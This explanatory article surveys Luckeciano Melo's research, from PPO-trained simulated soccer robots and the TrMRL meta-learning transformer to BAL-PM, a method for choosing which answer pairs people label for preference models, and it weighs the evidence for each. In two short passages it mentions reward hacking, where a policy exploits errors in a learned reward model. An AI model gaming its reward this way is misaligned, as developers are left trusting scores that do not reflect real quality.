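# Luckeciano C. Melo's research on uncertainty-aware preference learning for language models

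## Who is Luckeciano C. Melo, and what did he work on before language models?

Luckeciano C. Melo is a Brazilian machine-learning researcher and a doctoral student at the University of Oxford. His main contribution to AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems behave as people intend, is BAL-PM, a 2024 method for choosing which pairs of language-model answers people should compare, so that a model can learn people's preferences from fewer comparisons. He previously worked on reinforcement learning (RL), which trains a system by trial and error to choose actions that earn a high reward. His research in that field was on simulated soccer robots and then on agents that work out what a new task requires while performing it.

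Melo earned a degree in computer engineering (2018) and a master's (2019) at Brazil's Aeronautics Institute of Technology (ITA). His master's thesis, on the motions of humanoid robots, won the Brazilian Robotics Society's prize for best dissertation. He joined Microsoft in Vancouver as a software engineer in 2020 and moved to the Bing search team in Seattle a year later as an applied scientist. According to his online CV (Melo, 2023), he built a pipeline there in which a language model helped label web documents at considerably lower cost. BAL-PM later addressed the same problem, the expense of labelled data. From 2019 to 2023 he also led RL research part-time at Deep Learning Brazil, a laboratory that applied RL to food-delivery recommendations and debt collection.

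In October 2023 he began a DPhil, Oxford's name for a PhD, in the Oxford Applied and Theoretical Machine Learning group (OATML), under Yarin Gal and Alessandro Abate. His OATML member page, *Luckeciano Carvalho Melo*, still listed him as a student in November 2026. According to the page, he thinks capable agents need rich representations of the things in the world, a learned model of how the world behaves, and a way to adapt quickly to situations unlike those in training. He had worked on fast adaptation for several years before Oxford.

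### Soccer robots

In the RoboCup 3D Soccer Simulation League, teams of up to eleven simulated humanoid robots compete against each other. Each robot is modelled on the NAO, which is about 57 centimetres tall, and has 22 joints that a team's program must control every 20 milliseconds. Programmers commonly design a kick by hand as a series of postures, or keyframes, and the computer interpolates between them. Designing kicks this way is slow and often produces mediocre results.

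Melo first tried teaching robots by imitation. In *Learning Humanoid Robot Motions Through Deep Neural Networks*, Melo, Maximo and da Cunha (2019) recorded the joint angles of an existing motion 50 times a second and trained a small neural network to reproduce them. The network has two hidden layers and 5,123 adjustable numbers. Its only input is the time since the motion began, and it outputs 22 joint angles and a signal for whether the motion has ended. For a kick, the average error was 0.018 radians, about one degree. The copy looked the same as the original, but it performed worse. It succeeded in 52.6% of kicks and sent the ball 7.16 metres on average, compared with 64.5% and 8.92 metres for the original.

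The results for walking were worse. The team changed the simulator's code to record the walk of UT Austin Villa, then the reigning champions, but the copy moved at 0.23 metres per second, compared with 0.87 for the original. The network's only input is the time, so it cannot correct a robot that has begun to drift. Melo and colleagues concluded that learned motions perform about as well as the originals, which is roughly true of the kick but not of the walk. They also saw these networks as possible starting points for RL.

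RL needs no motion to copy. At each time step, the robot's policy, here a neural network, picks an action based on the current state, and the simulator returns a new state and a number, the reward. Training adjusts the network to raise the expected total reward over an episode (one run of the task). That total is the sum of γᵗrₜ, where rₜ is the reward at step t and the discount factor γ, typically just below 1, makes later rewards count for less.

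The algorithm Melo used for this was Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), which John Schulman and colleagues published in 2017. After a batch of trial runs, PPO estimates an advantage A for each action, meaning how much better it turned out than the policy's usual result from that state. The obvious next step is to make actions with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. But the estimates are noisy, and one oversized update can wreck a policy that was working. PPO therefore compares the new policy with the old one through the ratio ρ, the probability of the action under the new policy divided by its probability under the old, and maximises the average of

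min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)A).

The clip function keeps ρ between the two bounds. With ε at 0.1, as in the running experiments, the objective stops increasing once a good action has become 10% more likely. The policy improves in small steps, using fresh data for each one.

Melo and Máximo (2019), in *Learning Humanoid Robot Running Skills through Proximal Policy Optimization*, used PPO to teach a humanoid robot to run from scratch. The network takes 89 numbers as input: the angles of 20 joints, the height and heading of the torso, the centre of mass, gyroscope and accelerometer readings, the pressure on each foot, three counters that track time and the rhythm of the steps, and the rate of change of everything except the counters. It outputs target joint angles, which a simple controller turns into joint speeds. The reward is the distance the robot has moved forward since the last time step,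 with no term for how it runs.

A fall ended the episode, so the robot had to stay upright to keep collecting reward. Training had two stages. In the first, the episode also ended at a finish line 28 metres away, so a robot that ran faster had less time to collect reward. The second stage replaced the finish line with a fixed episode length of 400 time steps, or eight seconds. Each stage took 200 million time steps, about 20 hours on a cluster with 19 copies of the robot gathering data.

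The robot reached a top speed of 3.91 metres per second, roughly 50% above the previous best in the simulator, and strayed on average 1.52 degrees from a straight line over 1,000 runs. It passed the old record after about 72 million steps. The paper won the best-paper award at the 2019 Latin American Robotics Symposium. The previous record-holders had also used PPO with the same joint control. Melo and Máximo changed the inputs, the training settings and the way they collected data together, so it is hard to tell how much each change contributed. They name torso height and centre of mass as important inputs but don't report separate trials for them. PPO was becoming a common tool in the league. *Coordination and Machine Learning in Multi-Robot Systems* (2023) describes another team's sprint, also trained with 200 million steps of PPO, at more than three times the speed of the best teams'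 walks.

A soccer player needs many related skills that a running policy lacks, such as kicks of every length. In *Bottom-Up Meta-Policy Search*, Melo, Maximo and da Cunha (2019) trained a separate expert for each kick distance from 7 to 18 metres, in half-metre steps, and then trained a single network to imitate them all, with the target distance as an extra input. For a distance not used in training, the program tried the network's kicks for nearby distances and kept the one that landed closest to the target, which reduced the average error to between 40 and 45 centimetres.

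### Learning to adapt

That search was a step into meta-learning, or learning how to learn. *A Survey of Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (Beck, Vuorio and colleagues, 2023) defines the goal of the most common form of meta-reinforcement learning (meta-RL) as a policy that can adapt to any new task from a distribution of tasks with as little data as possible. The tasks usually share the same states and actions but differ in their rewards or in how the world responds. Nobody tells the agent which task it faces.

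One family of methods trains a network's weights over many tasks and then freezes them, so the agent adapts only through its memory of recent events. The best-known early method, RL² (2016), used a recurrent network, which compresses the past into a single running summary. Melo's sole-author paper *Transformers are Meta-Reinforcement Learners* (2022) replaced the recurrent network with a transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, which can refer back to each recent step directly. He called the method TrMRL and presented it at the International Conference on Machine Learning.

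One of his test environments, HalfCheetahVel, shows what the memory has to do. A simulated cheetah must run at a target speed it isn't told, and its reward depends on the gap between its speed and the target. If it runs at speed 1 and the reward implies a gap of 0.5, the target could be 0.5 or 1.5. A few more steps at other speeds are enough to tell which, provided the agent can combine the information from all the steps.

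TrMRL does this in stages. At each time step a learned function turns the state, the action, the reward and a flag for the end of an episode into a vector, which Melo calls a working memory. The network keeps a fixed number of these and drops the oldest as a new one arrives. From each working memory it computes three further vectors: a query q, a key k and a value v. Self-attention compares the query of the current step with the key of every step n in the window and gives that step the weight

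αₙ = exp(q·kₙ/√d) / Σⱼ exp(q·kⱼ/√d),

where d is the length of the vectors and the sum runs over all the steps so far. The weights add up to 1. The output is the weighted average of the values, α₁v₁ + α₂v₂ and so on up to the present, and it serves as the agent's representation of the task. Further layers repeat the operation on the output of the layer below. Melo borrows a term from psychology and calls these later vectors episodic memories. The last one for the current step goes to the part of the network that chooses the action.

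Melo justifies using an average to represent a task by treating each task as a probability distribution over working memories. Two tasks overlap wherever the same experience would fit both. When he plotted the working memories from HalfCheetahVel, those for a target speed of 1.0 lay between those for 0.5 and 1.5. Similar tasks were close together, which would let the network apply what it had learned from one task to another.

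He also presents a theorem that the output of self-attention has a Bayes risk no higher than that of the best single memory it averages. The Bayes risk of a representation is its expected loss when one does not know which of several candidates is right. The loss here is negative cosine similarity, which is low when two vectors point the same way.

The proof in Melo's appendix assumes that the attention weights are the correct probabilities of the candidates, but nothing guarantees that training produces such weights. The algebra also has a slip. It compares plain dot products, and in that form the inequality can fail. For two perpendicular vectors of length 1 with weights 0.8 and 0.2, the average scores 0.68 and the first vector alone scores 0.8. The result holds if the value vectors have length 1 and one rescales the average to length 1, as cosine similarity implicitly does, which raises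 the average's score to 0.82. Even then, the result is about averages and does not show that the network has identified the task.

His experiment leaves a similar gap. In one trained policy, the episodic memories got closer to the final layer's output with each layer, and a linear model could predict the policy's actions from them with less and less error. Both results agree with the theorem, but one would expect later layers to do better in any case, because the first test compares each layer with the final one and the second predicts actions that the policy computes from the final layer.

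Transformers were hard to train with RL because their early updates are erratic. Engineers usually control this by starting with very small steps. In RL an erratic start does lasting damage, because the policy also decides what data the agent collects. For example, a simulated cheetah that has fallen over keeps exploring from the ground. Earlier attempts had altered the architecture or restricted its inputs. Melo kept the standard design and changed only the starting weights, using T-Fixup, a scheme that other researchers had published in 2020. It limits the size of the first updates by multiplying certain initial weight matrices by 0.67 divided by the fourth root of the number of layers. This was crucial in HalfCheetahVel but made no difference in a task where a robot arm reaches for a point, because even random movements earn informative rewards there.

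Melo compared TrMRL with four other methods: RL²; MAML, which learns starting weights that a few more training steps can adapt; PEARL, which infers a compact description of the task and reuses old data; and VariBAD, which keeps an explicit estimate of its uncertainty about the task. Yarin Gal, later his supervisor, co-wrote the VariBAD paper. Two of the test environments involve running, and three come from Meta-World, a set of tasks for a robot arm. The results are averages over three training runs.

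| Environment | What changes between tasks | TrMRL's result in training |
|---|---|---|
| AntDir | Run forwards or backwards | Level with VariBAD; PEARL best |
| HalfCheetahVel | Target speed, from 0 to 3 | Needed far less data than VariBAD; PEARL best |
| Reach-v2 | Position of the point to reach | Level with VariBAD |
| Push-v2 | Positions of the object and the goal | Behind VariBAD |
| ML45-Train | 45 different arm tasks | Best of the five |

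TrMRL's clearest advantage was how quickly it adapted. In HalfCheetahVel it reached its best performance about 20 time steps into a new task, while PEARL and MAML needed whole episodes. It also performed best when Melo set target speeds between 3 and 4, higher than any in training. Hoppmann and Scholz (2026), in *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, read its score off his graphs as a steady −100 or so, compared with about −150 for RL² and between −100 and −300 for VariBAD. This test covered only one environment and speeds modestly above the training range. TrMRL's win on ML45-Train, the most varied of the five, was on tasks the agents had trained on.

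On Push-v2, where many different tasks can produce the same experience for a while, TrMRL lost to the method that tracked its own uncertainty. Melo noted that one could train a transformer with VariBAD's objective, but left that for later. Hoppmann and Scholz describe DeepMind's Adaptive Agent (2023), which learns new tasks in a large simulated world about as fast as people do, as this combination on a far larger scale. They count TrMRL as the landmark between VariBAD and the Adaptive Agent, but they overstate its theorem when they say it proves that self-attention minimises uncertainty about the task.

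*RL + Transformer = A General-Purpose Problem Solver* (2025) similarly treats TrMRL as an early case of in-context reinforcement learning, where a transformer improves its behaviour using the history in its input, and credits it with some ability to handle tasks slightly outside its training. *Hierarchical Transformers are Efficient Meta-Reinforcement Learners* (2024), a direct successor, finds that TrMRL's memory is too narrow because it relates steps within an episode but not whole episodes to one another, and that TrMRL struggles when tasks differ widely. This need not contradict Melo's result on ML45-Train, where TrMRL beat four other methods, because those methods may have struggled more.

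### From robots to language models

When RL is applied to language models, the policy is the language model and each action is the next word or piece of a word. The reward is harder to obtain, because a simulator can measure how many metres a robot has run but no instrument measures how good an answer is. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers to the same prompt, and developers train a reward model to give higher scores to the answers people prefer. An algorithm such as PPO then adjusts the language model to earn higher scores. Because the reward is learned, it can contain mistakes that the policy exploits, a failure known as reward hacking. The human comparisons are also expensive to collect. In the abstract of the BAL-PM paper, which OATML reproduces, Melo and his co-authors describe the selection and labelling of that data as "still a bottleneck".

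## How does BAL-PM choose which answers people should compare?

BAL-PM starts with a large pool of prompts, each with two answers that nobody has compared yet. For each label, a labeller reads a prompt and its two answers and picks the better one. The labelling budget covers only a fraction of the pool. The simplest policy is to choose comparisons at random. In active learning, an algorithm instead chooses the comparisons predicted to be most informative.

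Melo, Tigas and colleagues estimate in *Deep Bayesian Active Learning for Preference Modeling in Large Language Models* that 100,000 labels cost anywhere from hundreds to millions of dollars, and more in specialised fields such as medicine. Gleave and Irving (2022) calculated in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models* that one person would need over four years of full-time work to make 100,000 comparisons at five minutes each.

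The labels are also noisy. Labellers typically agree with one another only 60–75% of the time. BAL-PM's experiments use comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts from *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), where labellers agreed 72% of the time. Even the researchers who ran that project agreed with each other on only about 65% of the hardest comparisons.

Finally, developers have to buy labels in batches because retraining the model after every label would be far too slow. The learner must therefore choose hundreds of comparisons before it receives any of their labels.

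### From scores to probabilities

BAL-PM needs a preference model, which gives the probability that people prefer one answer to another. Like most reward models, it uses the Bradley–Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for ranking items by paired comparisons. Each answer y to a prompt x gets a score r(x, y), and the probability that people prefer y₁ to y₂ is

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = exp r(x, y₁) / (exp r(x, y₁) + exp r(x, y₂)).

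The probability that y₁ is preferred depends only on the difference between the scores. It is 50% when the scores are equal, about 73% when y₁'s score is higher by 1, and about 88% when y₁'s score is higher by 2. Training adjusts the scores to make the observed labels as probable as possible.

A prediction near 50% may mean that the model was trained on too few similar comparisons to predict which answer people like. This is epistemic uncertainty, and more labels reduce it. It may also mean that people are evenly split, even though the model had enough data. This is aleatoric uncertainty, and another label for such a comparison adds little information.

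A single model's prediction can't separate the two, so one approach is to use an ensemble, a group of models trained on the same task from different random starting points. If the models make confident predictions that contradict each other, the data so far fit several explanations, and a label would help decide between them. If they all predict 50%, their predictions agree that people are equally likely to prefer either answer.

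### Scoring comparisons with BALD

Houlsby, Huszár and colleagues (2011), in *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning*, turned this idea into a formula, which they named Bayesian Active Learning by Disagreement (BALD). BALD selects the example whose label would, on average, most reduce uncertainty about the model's parameters. Calculating this reduction directly would require updating the model for every candidate example and every possible label. BALD avoids this by using a result from information theory, which shows that a label carries as much information about the parameters as the parameters carry about the label. The second quantity can be calculated from the current model's predictions alone.

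For a yes-or-no outcome with probability p, uncertainty is the entropy

h(p) = −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p).

With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. Entropy is zero when the outcome is certain and peaks at 0.693 nats when p is 0.5. If an ensemble has K members with predictions p₁ to p_K, and p̄ is their average, the BALD score is

U = h(p̄) − (1/K) Σₖ h(pₖ).

The first term is the ensemble's total uncertainty. The second is the average uncertainty of its individual members, which estimates the aleatoric part. The difference is the epistemic part.

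Suppose two members predict 0.9 and 0.1. The average is 0.5, so the first term is 0.693. Each member alone has an entropy of 0.325, which leaves a score of about 0.37 nats. If both members predict 0.5, both terms are 0.693 and the score is 0. A rule based only on how close the average prediction is to 50% would rate the two comparisons equally.

Houlsby and co-authors had already applied BALD to preferences between pairs of items, using Gaussian processes, a statistical method that predates modern deep learning. The difficulty for language models was using BALD's score with large neural networks and large batches.

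### Why BALD buys near-duplicates

Filling a batch of b comparisons with the b highest-scoring ones works badly when the pool contains similar items, because they get similar scores. If the ensemble's predictions disagree about one pair of summaries of a Reddit post, they will probably disagree about other pairs for that post too, and all of those pairs will get high scores. Once one pair is labeled, labeling the others may add little information.

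If the pool holds two identical copies of the comparison on which the two ensemble members predict 0.9 and 0.1, BALD adds their scores and values the pair at 0.74 nats. But learning which of two equally plausible members is right can provide at most 0.693 nats. Scoring the copies jointly gives about 0.51 nats, so the second copy adds about 0.15 rather than another 0.37. It still adds something because labels are noisy, and a second label gives more evidence about which member is right.

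Kirsch, van Amersfoort and Gal (2019), in *BatchBALD*, demonstrated the problem with images of handwritten digits. They tripled the dataset by adding two slightly noisy copies of every image and requested labels ten at a time. BALD did worse than random choice, while their method, which scores the batch jointly, still worked. On the original images, their method needed a median of 90 labels to reach 90% accuracy, compared with 120 for BALD.

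However, joint scoring takes a lot of computation. BatchBALD avoids searching every possible batch by adding one item at a time, but it must still account for the combinations of labels that the batch might receive. For 320 comparisons with two possible outcomes each, there are 2³²⁰ combinations. Sampling some of them makes the calculation possible, but Melo and his co-authors, who include Gal, judged that even this version requires too much computation for language models.

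*Stochastic Batch Acquisition* (2021) uses a remedy that takes less computation. It keeps the individual scores but draws the batch at random, giving higher-scoring items a better chance. This makes a batch of near-duplicates less likely without measuring whether any two items are alike. One version, PowerBALD, outperforms plain BALD.

### An earlier failure with language models

Gleave and Irving had already tried ensemble-based active learning on the Reddit summaries, but after 4,096 labels their model was not significantly more accurate than one trained on random comparisons. They built the ensemble from copies of one pre-trained language model with 417 million parameters. They gave each copy a new, randomly initialised final layer, then trained the whole network on its own random selection of the training data. At each step they drew 16 comparisons at random and labelled the one on which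 the members' predictions varied most. Two other selection rules did no better.

To find out why, Gleave and Irving trained a model on the full dataset and used it in place of the human labellers, so that they knew the true probability behind every label. The ensemble's disagreement was only weakly correlated with its errors, with a rank correlation of at most 0.36 even for 42 members. The researchers suspected that the members were too similar, because all started from the same pre-trained model. In a 2017 study by Paul Christiano and colleagues, the networks didn't share a pre-trained starting point, and a similar method worked in about three quarters of the simulated robotics tasks and Atari games.

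Melo and colleagues instead argue that naive use of epistemic uncertainty leads the learner to select redundant comparisons. This explains BALD's failure in large batches well, but it fits Gleave and Irving's experiment less well. Their learner chose the best of 16 random candidates, which limits how heavily it can concentrate on one part of the pool, and their test with known probabilities found a fault in the uncertainty estimates themselves. Both problems could be real, and BAL-PM is designed to fix the redundancy.

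Active selection has also disappointed with newer models. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested it with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. The selection rule favoured prompts on which the model was unsure what to write, and then pairs of answers with the largest gap in implied reward. It barely improved on random choice in how often a judge model preferred the trained model's answers, and each round took about 20 times as long. With one small model, Gemma-2B, some runs using random choice lost much of their general ability, and active selection avoided this.

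These results are only indirect evidence about BAL-PM. When a pair has a large reward gap, the model predicts the outcome confidently, so BALD would tend to give the pair a low score. Oh and colleagues also didn't test any method that selects for variety.

### How BAL-PM works

BAL-PM keeps BALD's score and adds a reward for prompts unlike those it has already chosen.

A language model converts each prompt in the pool, both alone and with each of its answers, into an embedding, a list of thousands of numbers that represents the text's content. The model's weights never change, so the program only has to compute the embeddings once, and it stores them to reuse for the rest of the process.

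An ensemble of small neural networks, which Melo and colleagues call adapters, scores each answer from the stored embeddings of the prompt and answer. The Bradley–Terry formula turns each network's two scores for a comparison into a probability, and the BALD formula turns these probabilities into U. Training the adapters takes much less computation than training several copies of a language model. But they all depend on the same frozen features, so Gleave and Irving's worry that ensemble members may be too alike still applies.

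*ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026), a system for producing preference data, also puts an ensemble of small networks on a frozen language model. It measures uncertainty by how much the networks' scores for a single answer vary, whereas BAL-PM uses their predictions for a pair. The difference can matter because a network that scores both answers 1 point higher than the other networks do still makes the same prediction for the pair.

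**Scoring each candidate.** BAL-PM chooses the comparison with the highest value of

U + βH,

where H measures how much the prompt would add to the variety of the chosen set, and β sets how much variety counts relative to epistemic uncertainty. Variety here also means entropy, but of a different thing. U concerns the probable outcome of a comparison, while H concerns how widely the chosen prompts are spread through the space of embeddings. A set with many near-identical prompts has low entropy, and a widely scattered set has high entropy.

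**Estimating the spread.** Nobody has a formula for the distribution of prompts, so BAL-PM has to estimate the entropy from the points themselves. It adapts a method that Kraskov, Stögbauer and Grassberger introduced in *Estimating Mutual Information*, based on the distances between points and their nearest neighbours. Leaving out constants that are the same for every candidate, a prompt x contributes

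H(x) = log D(x) − ψ(n(x) + 1)/d.

D(x) is the width of a neighbourhood around x that just reaches x's k-th nearest neighbour, for a fixed k. n(x) is the number of prompts in this neighbourhood that BAL-PM has already chosen, and d is the number of dimensions. The digamma function ψ behaves much like a logarithm, with ψ(1) about −0.58, ψ(2) about 0.42 and ψ(3) about 0.92.

The formula roughly measures how sparsely the chosen prompts cover the area around x. The volume of a neighbourhood grows as D to the power d, so n divided by that volume is a density. The negative logarithm of this density, divided by d, is approximately the expression above. A prompt scores well if it is far from other prompts or if BAL-PM has chosen few of its neighbours.

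BAL-PM finds the nearest neighbours in the whole pool, including prompts it has not chosen. Early on it has chosen only a few hundred, and distances between so few points don't reliably show how prompts are spread across a space with thousands of dimensions. The unlabelled prompts add more points without extra human labelling, since an embedding requires no label. Using the whole pool also saves computation. Choosing a prompt moves it from the unlabelled group to the labelled group but leaves the combined set unchanged, so D(x) stays the same throughout.

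**Filling the batch.** After each pick, BAL-PM raises n by 1 for every prompt whose neighbourhood contains the new one. It can do this immediately because n depends on the chosen prompts, not their labels. U stays fixed until the labels arrive. The first pick in a neighbourhood lowers the scores of the remaining candidates there by β/d, the second by β/(2d) and the third by β/(3d). BAL-PM can still return to a crowded neighbourhood if the ensemble disagrees strongly enough to offset the lower scores.

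Once the batch contains 320 comparisons, people label them. The program then adds the labels to the training data, retrains the ensemble, recalculates U for the rest of the pool and starts the next batch.

### A worked selection

As an illustration with made-up numbers, suppose a batch has room for two comparisons and the pool contains three. A and B are different pairs of answers to the same prompt, and C has a different prompt. BAL-PM has not yet chosen anything near either prompt. Let β = 0.01, d = 1 and D = 1 for all three, so log D is 0 and only the count matters.

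| Comparison | Prompt | U (BALD's score) | BAL-PM's score at first | BAL-PM's score after picking A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Shared with B | 0.050 | 0.056 | Already chosen |
| B | Shared with A | 0.049 | 0.055 | 0.045 |
| C | New | 0.045 | 0.051 | 0.051 |

BALD picks A and B, the comparisons with the two highest values of U. BAL-PM also picks A first. The count n starts at 0 for every comparison, so each gets the same bonus of 0.01 × 0.58, or about 0.006, and the order doesn't change. Picking A raises B's count to 1, which turns B's bonus into a penalty of about 0.004 and lowers its score to about 0.045. C's score is still 0.051, so BAL-PM picks C second.

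The selection here depends on β. B leads C by 0.004 in U, but the first pick lowers B's score by 0.01, which puts C ahead. With β at 0.001, the reduction would be only 0.001, and BAL-PM would choose A and B, as BALD does.

### The number of dimensions

The same example shows why d matters. In the entropy formula, d is supposed to be the number of dimensions of the embedding space, which is in the thousands. Melo and colleagues instead tuned it as a setting and ended up with 1.

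The formula divides the count term by d, so this gives the term thousands of times more weight than the nominal dimension would. With d at 4,000, picking A would lower B's score by 0.0000025 instead of 0.01. B would stay ahead of C, and BAL-PM would make the same choice as BALD. The log D term would still favour isolated prompts, but the prompts already in the batch would hardly affect the next choice.

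A smaller number is partly justified, since embeddings usually vary along far fewer directions than they have coordinates. But the number of directions is unlikely to be 1, so with this setting H is better understood as an adjustable penalty for crowding than as an accurate estimate of entropy. Experiments have to show whether it works. H also depends on the language model placing similar prompts close together, and Melo and colleagues list this reliance on the quality of the feature space as a limitation.

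### Variety in prompts or in answers

H depends only on the prompts, so two comparisons with unrelated prompts count as varied even if both test the same thing, such as whether people prefer a short answer to a long one.

Shen, Sun and Ton (2025), in *Reviving The Classics*, measure variety in the comparisons themselves. They represent each comparison by the difference Δ between its two answers' features, taken from the last hidden layer of the reward model, and choose a batch to maximise the determinant of

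Σ p(1 − p)ΔΔᵀ,

where p is the predicted probability that people prefer the first answer. This is a classical method from statistics called D-optimal design. The determinant grows most when the differences point in many directions, so a second copy of a comparison adds less than a new kind of comparison would. The factor p(1 − p) favours close contests, for the same reason that a match between a world chess champion and a beginner reveals little about either player. One formula thus covers both informativeness and variety, and there is no β to tune.

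Shen and colleagues compared D-optimal design with other methods, including BatchBALD but not BAL-PM, on three language models of 2 to 8 billion parameters. D-optimal design was more accurate and more stable than the others. They used existing reward models instead of people to supply the labels.

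## How many labels does BAL-PM save, and how far does the evidence reach?

To measure the savings, Melo and colleagues simulated a labelling project using existing labels. They took a pool of about 92,000 comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts and hid which summary the human labeller had preferred. BAL-PM and the competing methods each selected comparisons in batches, and the researchers revealed only the labels for those comparisons. After each batch, they retrained the preference model and tested it on 50,719 other Reddit comparisons. They repeated the process with five random seeds.

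They also tested the model on 2,284 comparisons between summaries of CNN and Daily Mail news articles (the CNN/DM dataset). They used none of these in training.

Both tests score a model by its average log-likelihood, which is the average logarithm of the probability it gave to the label people chose. A model that always predicts 50% scores −0.693. Even a perfect model can't reach 0, because people disagree. If they split 70 to 30 on every comparison, the best possible average would be −0.611. Overconfidence can lower the score a lot, because a 90% prediction scores −0.105 when it is right and −2.303 when it is wrong.

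### The savings

On the Reddit data, BAL-PM needed 33% fewer labels than random choice to reach the same log-likelihood. If each comparison takes five minutes, that would save about 2,750 hours on a project that would otherwise need 100,000 labels, which is well over a year of full-time work for one person. BAL-PM also did better than the earlier methods that use BALD's scores to draw randomised batches. The saving was still 31–33% when Melo and colleagues took the embeddings from much larger language models, with 70 and 140 billion parameters.

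On the news articles, the saving was 68%. Every training label came from Reddit, so this means that a model trained on Reddit comparisons chosen by BAL-PM needed about a third as many of them to perform equally well on news. It doesn't show that a team collecting comparisons of news summaries would need 68% fewer labels. Such transfer is plausible for a method that seeks out varied prompts, and it is useful because developers can't collect labels for every kind of text their models will handle.

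Percentages like these can also exaggerate small differences. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that random choice scores −0.640 after 10,000 labels and −0.635 after 30,000. A method that reaches −0.635 after 10,000 labels has saved two thirds of the labels, but it scores only 0.005 higher than random choice does with the same number of labels. The apparent saving is larger when the curve for random choice is flatter, and curves are likely to be flatter when the test data differ from the training data, as they do here.

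Melo and colleagues also report that a model trained on about 24,000 labels chosen by BAL-PM performed as well as one trained on the full set of 92,858. Much of this 74% saving probably comes from the diminishing returns of extra labels, which help random choice too. If BAL-PM still needs 33% fewer labels than random choice at this point, random choice would match the full set with about 36,000 labels, well under half of the total.

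### What each part contributes

BAL-PM's score adds U, the ensemble's epistemic uncertainty, to H, the reward for varied prompts. Melo and colleagues removed each term in turn and found that the combination worked better than either alone. Without H, the method is BALD. If U is removed instead, the score doesn't depend on the labels, so one could choose every comparison before labelling any, and two comparisons that share a prompt get the same score.

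They also replaced epistemic uncertainty with total uncertainty, which includes disagreement between people. This did worse, as the theory behind BALD predicts.

The third ablation compares two ways of estimating variety. A simpler estimator measures distances only among the prompts already chosen, while BAL-PM's estimator uses the whole pool. Using the whole pool reduced the number of labels needed by about 20%, which supports including unlabelled prompts.

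BAL-PM needs only modest computation because it reuses its stored embeddings. For this pool, the large language model has to process at most about 186,000 prompts with answers, plus the prompts alone. The twentyfold slowdown that Oh and colleagues measured is a poor guide to BAL-PM's running time, since their method ranks new answers from a language model that is still training. Reaching 24,000 labels takes 75 batches of 320, and a team paying human labellers may find waiting for each batch more of a nuisance than the computation.

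### How much depends on repeated prompts?

The 92,000 comparisons in the pool share only about 14,000 distinct prompts, so a typical Reddit post appears six or seven times with different pairs of summaries. Melo and colleagues found that BALD selected the same prompts repeatedly much more often than BAL-PM did. This is good evidence for their diagnosis of BALD, but it doesn't show how many labels BAL-PM would save in a pool with less repetition.

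Random choice also repeats prompts in this pool. If the comparisons were spread evenly over the prompts, the first 14,000 random labels would cover about 9,300 prompts, while a learner that avoided repeats could cover 14,000. In a collection of chatbot queries where each prompt appeared once, random choice would never repeat a prompt. H could then help only by identifying different prompts with similar content, so BAL-PM's advantage over random choice might be smaller.

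BAL-PM might still save labels if each post had only one comparison, because U would still pick out the comparisons on which the ensemble disagrees, and real collections contain plenty of near-duplicates. Repeated posts are also common in practice, since the Reddit project, like many labelling projects, collected several comparisons per post. But all of BAL-PM's training runs used this one pool, so the 33% saving may be specific to pools like it. Rerunning the same test with a single comparison per post would be an easy way to find out.

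### From better predictions to better models

A preference model is meant to improve answers, through training or selection, and log-likelihood measures this only indirectly. Doubling every score in a Bradley–Terry model keeps the answers in the same order but moves the model's probabilities towards 0 and 1, which changes its log-likelihood. Part of an improvement in log-likelihood can therefore come from better-calibrated confidence, without any change in which answers the model prefers.

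A good log-likelihood on ordinary summaries also does not rule out reward hacking, because a language model in training may produce high-scoring answers unlike anything in the test set.

Melo and colleagues test the connection between log-likelihood and behaviour in a toy problem whose data are numbers between 0 and 1 instead of text. Preference models with higher log-likelihood led to better behaviour there, so the connection can hold in a simple problem. But the toy problem lacks the features that make reward hacking hard to prevent in language models, above all the enormous number of possible answers. They didn't train a language model on BAL-PM's preference model and ask people whether its summaries had improved. The 33% is therefore a saving in the labels needed to predict preferences, and the saving in labels needed to produce a well-behaved model could be larger or smaller.

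### The base model was not purely pre-trained

Melo and colleagues' table of base models includes a fine-tuned model, OpenHermes-2.5-Mistral-7B, although they describe the language models behind their embeddings as having had only unsupervised pre-training, which teaches a model to predict text but not to follow instructions. The model card, reproduced on the page *OpenHermes-2.5-Mistral-7B-GGUF*, describes it as a fine-tune of Mistral whose training data included a million entries, mostly written by GPT-4. In *OpenHermes-2.5-Mistral-7B*, the developer, teknium, tags it with "instruct", "synthetic data" and "distillation" (training one model on another's output).

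GPT-4 had been trained on human preferences, so a model that imitates its answers may already represent some of what people like. That would make preferences easier for the small networks to predict from its embeddings than from those of a purely pre-trained model.

The error affects the comparison with random choice less, because both methods used the same embeddings. It could still change the size of the saving, since H uses those embeddings to measure how similar prompts are.

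Melo and colleagues acknowledge this dependence on features as a limitation. They also acknowledge that BAL-PM may select nonsense prompts. A prompt made of random characters would probably lie far from all the others and so score high on H, and people would then spend time comparing answers to gibberish. This was unlikely to happen with the Reddit posts because the dataset was curated. Prompts typed into a public chatbot are messier, and a developer would probably have to filter them first.

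### Tests by other researchers

Later papers have compared many selection methods, but none of the papers discussed below tests BAL-PM. At most, they test a rule that resembles one of its two parts, or a different way of combining informativeness with variety.

*Active Reward Modeling*, Shen and colleagues' 2025 paper on D-optimal design at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), offers the most encouraging evidence for the general approach. It compares eight methods for choosing comparisons, using prompts about being helpful and avoiding harm. In each round the program drew 500 prompts with ten answers each. Ten answers form 45 pairs, so there were 22,500 possible comparisons, and each method chose between 125 and 1,000 from a random subset of 20,000.

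Shen and colleagues scored each reward model on how closely its ranking of 500 answers to the same prompt agreed with that of the reward model supplying the labels, and on the quality of the answer it ranked first. The second measure is closer than log-likelihood to how developers use reward models. D-optimal design and a version of it that takes earlier labels into account did best on both measures across five seeds. Shen and colleagues plotted these results as learning curves and gave no percentage of labels saved to compare with BAL-PM's 33%.

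H gives the same score to every comparison from a given prompt, a weakness that their design reveals and the Reddit pool would partly hide. Their prompts have up to 45 comparisons each, so a method's success depends largely on choosing the right pair of answers. D-optimal design distinguishes between these pairs. It also benefited from small batches, and retraining on 10,000 labels took only a few minutes. All eight methods improved when labellers could compare answers to different prompts, which BAL-PM's experiments don't include.

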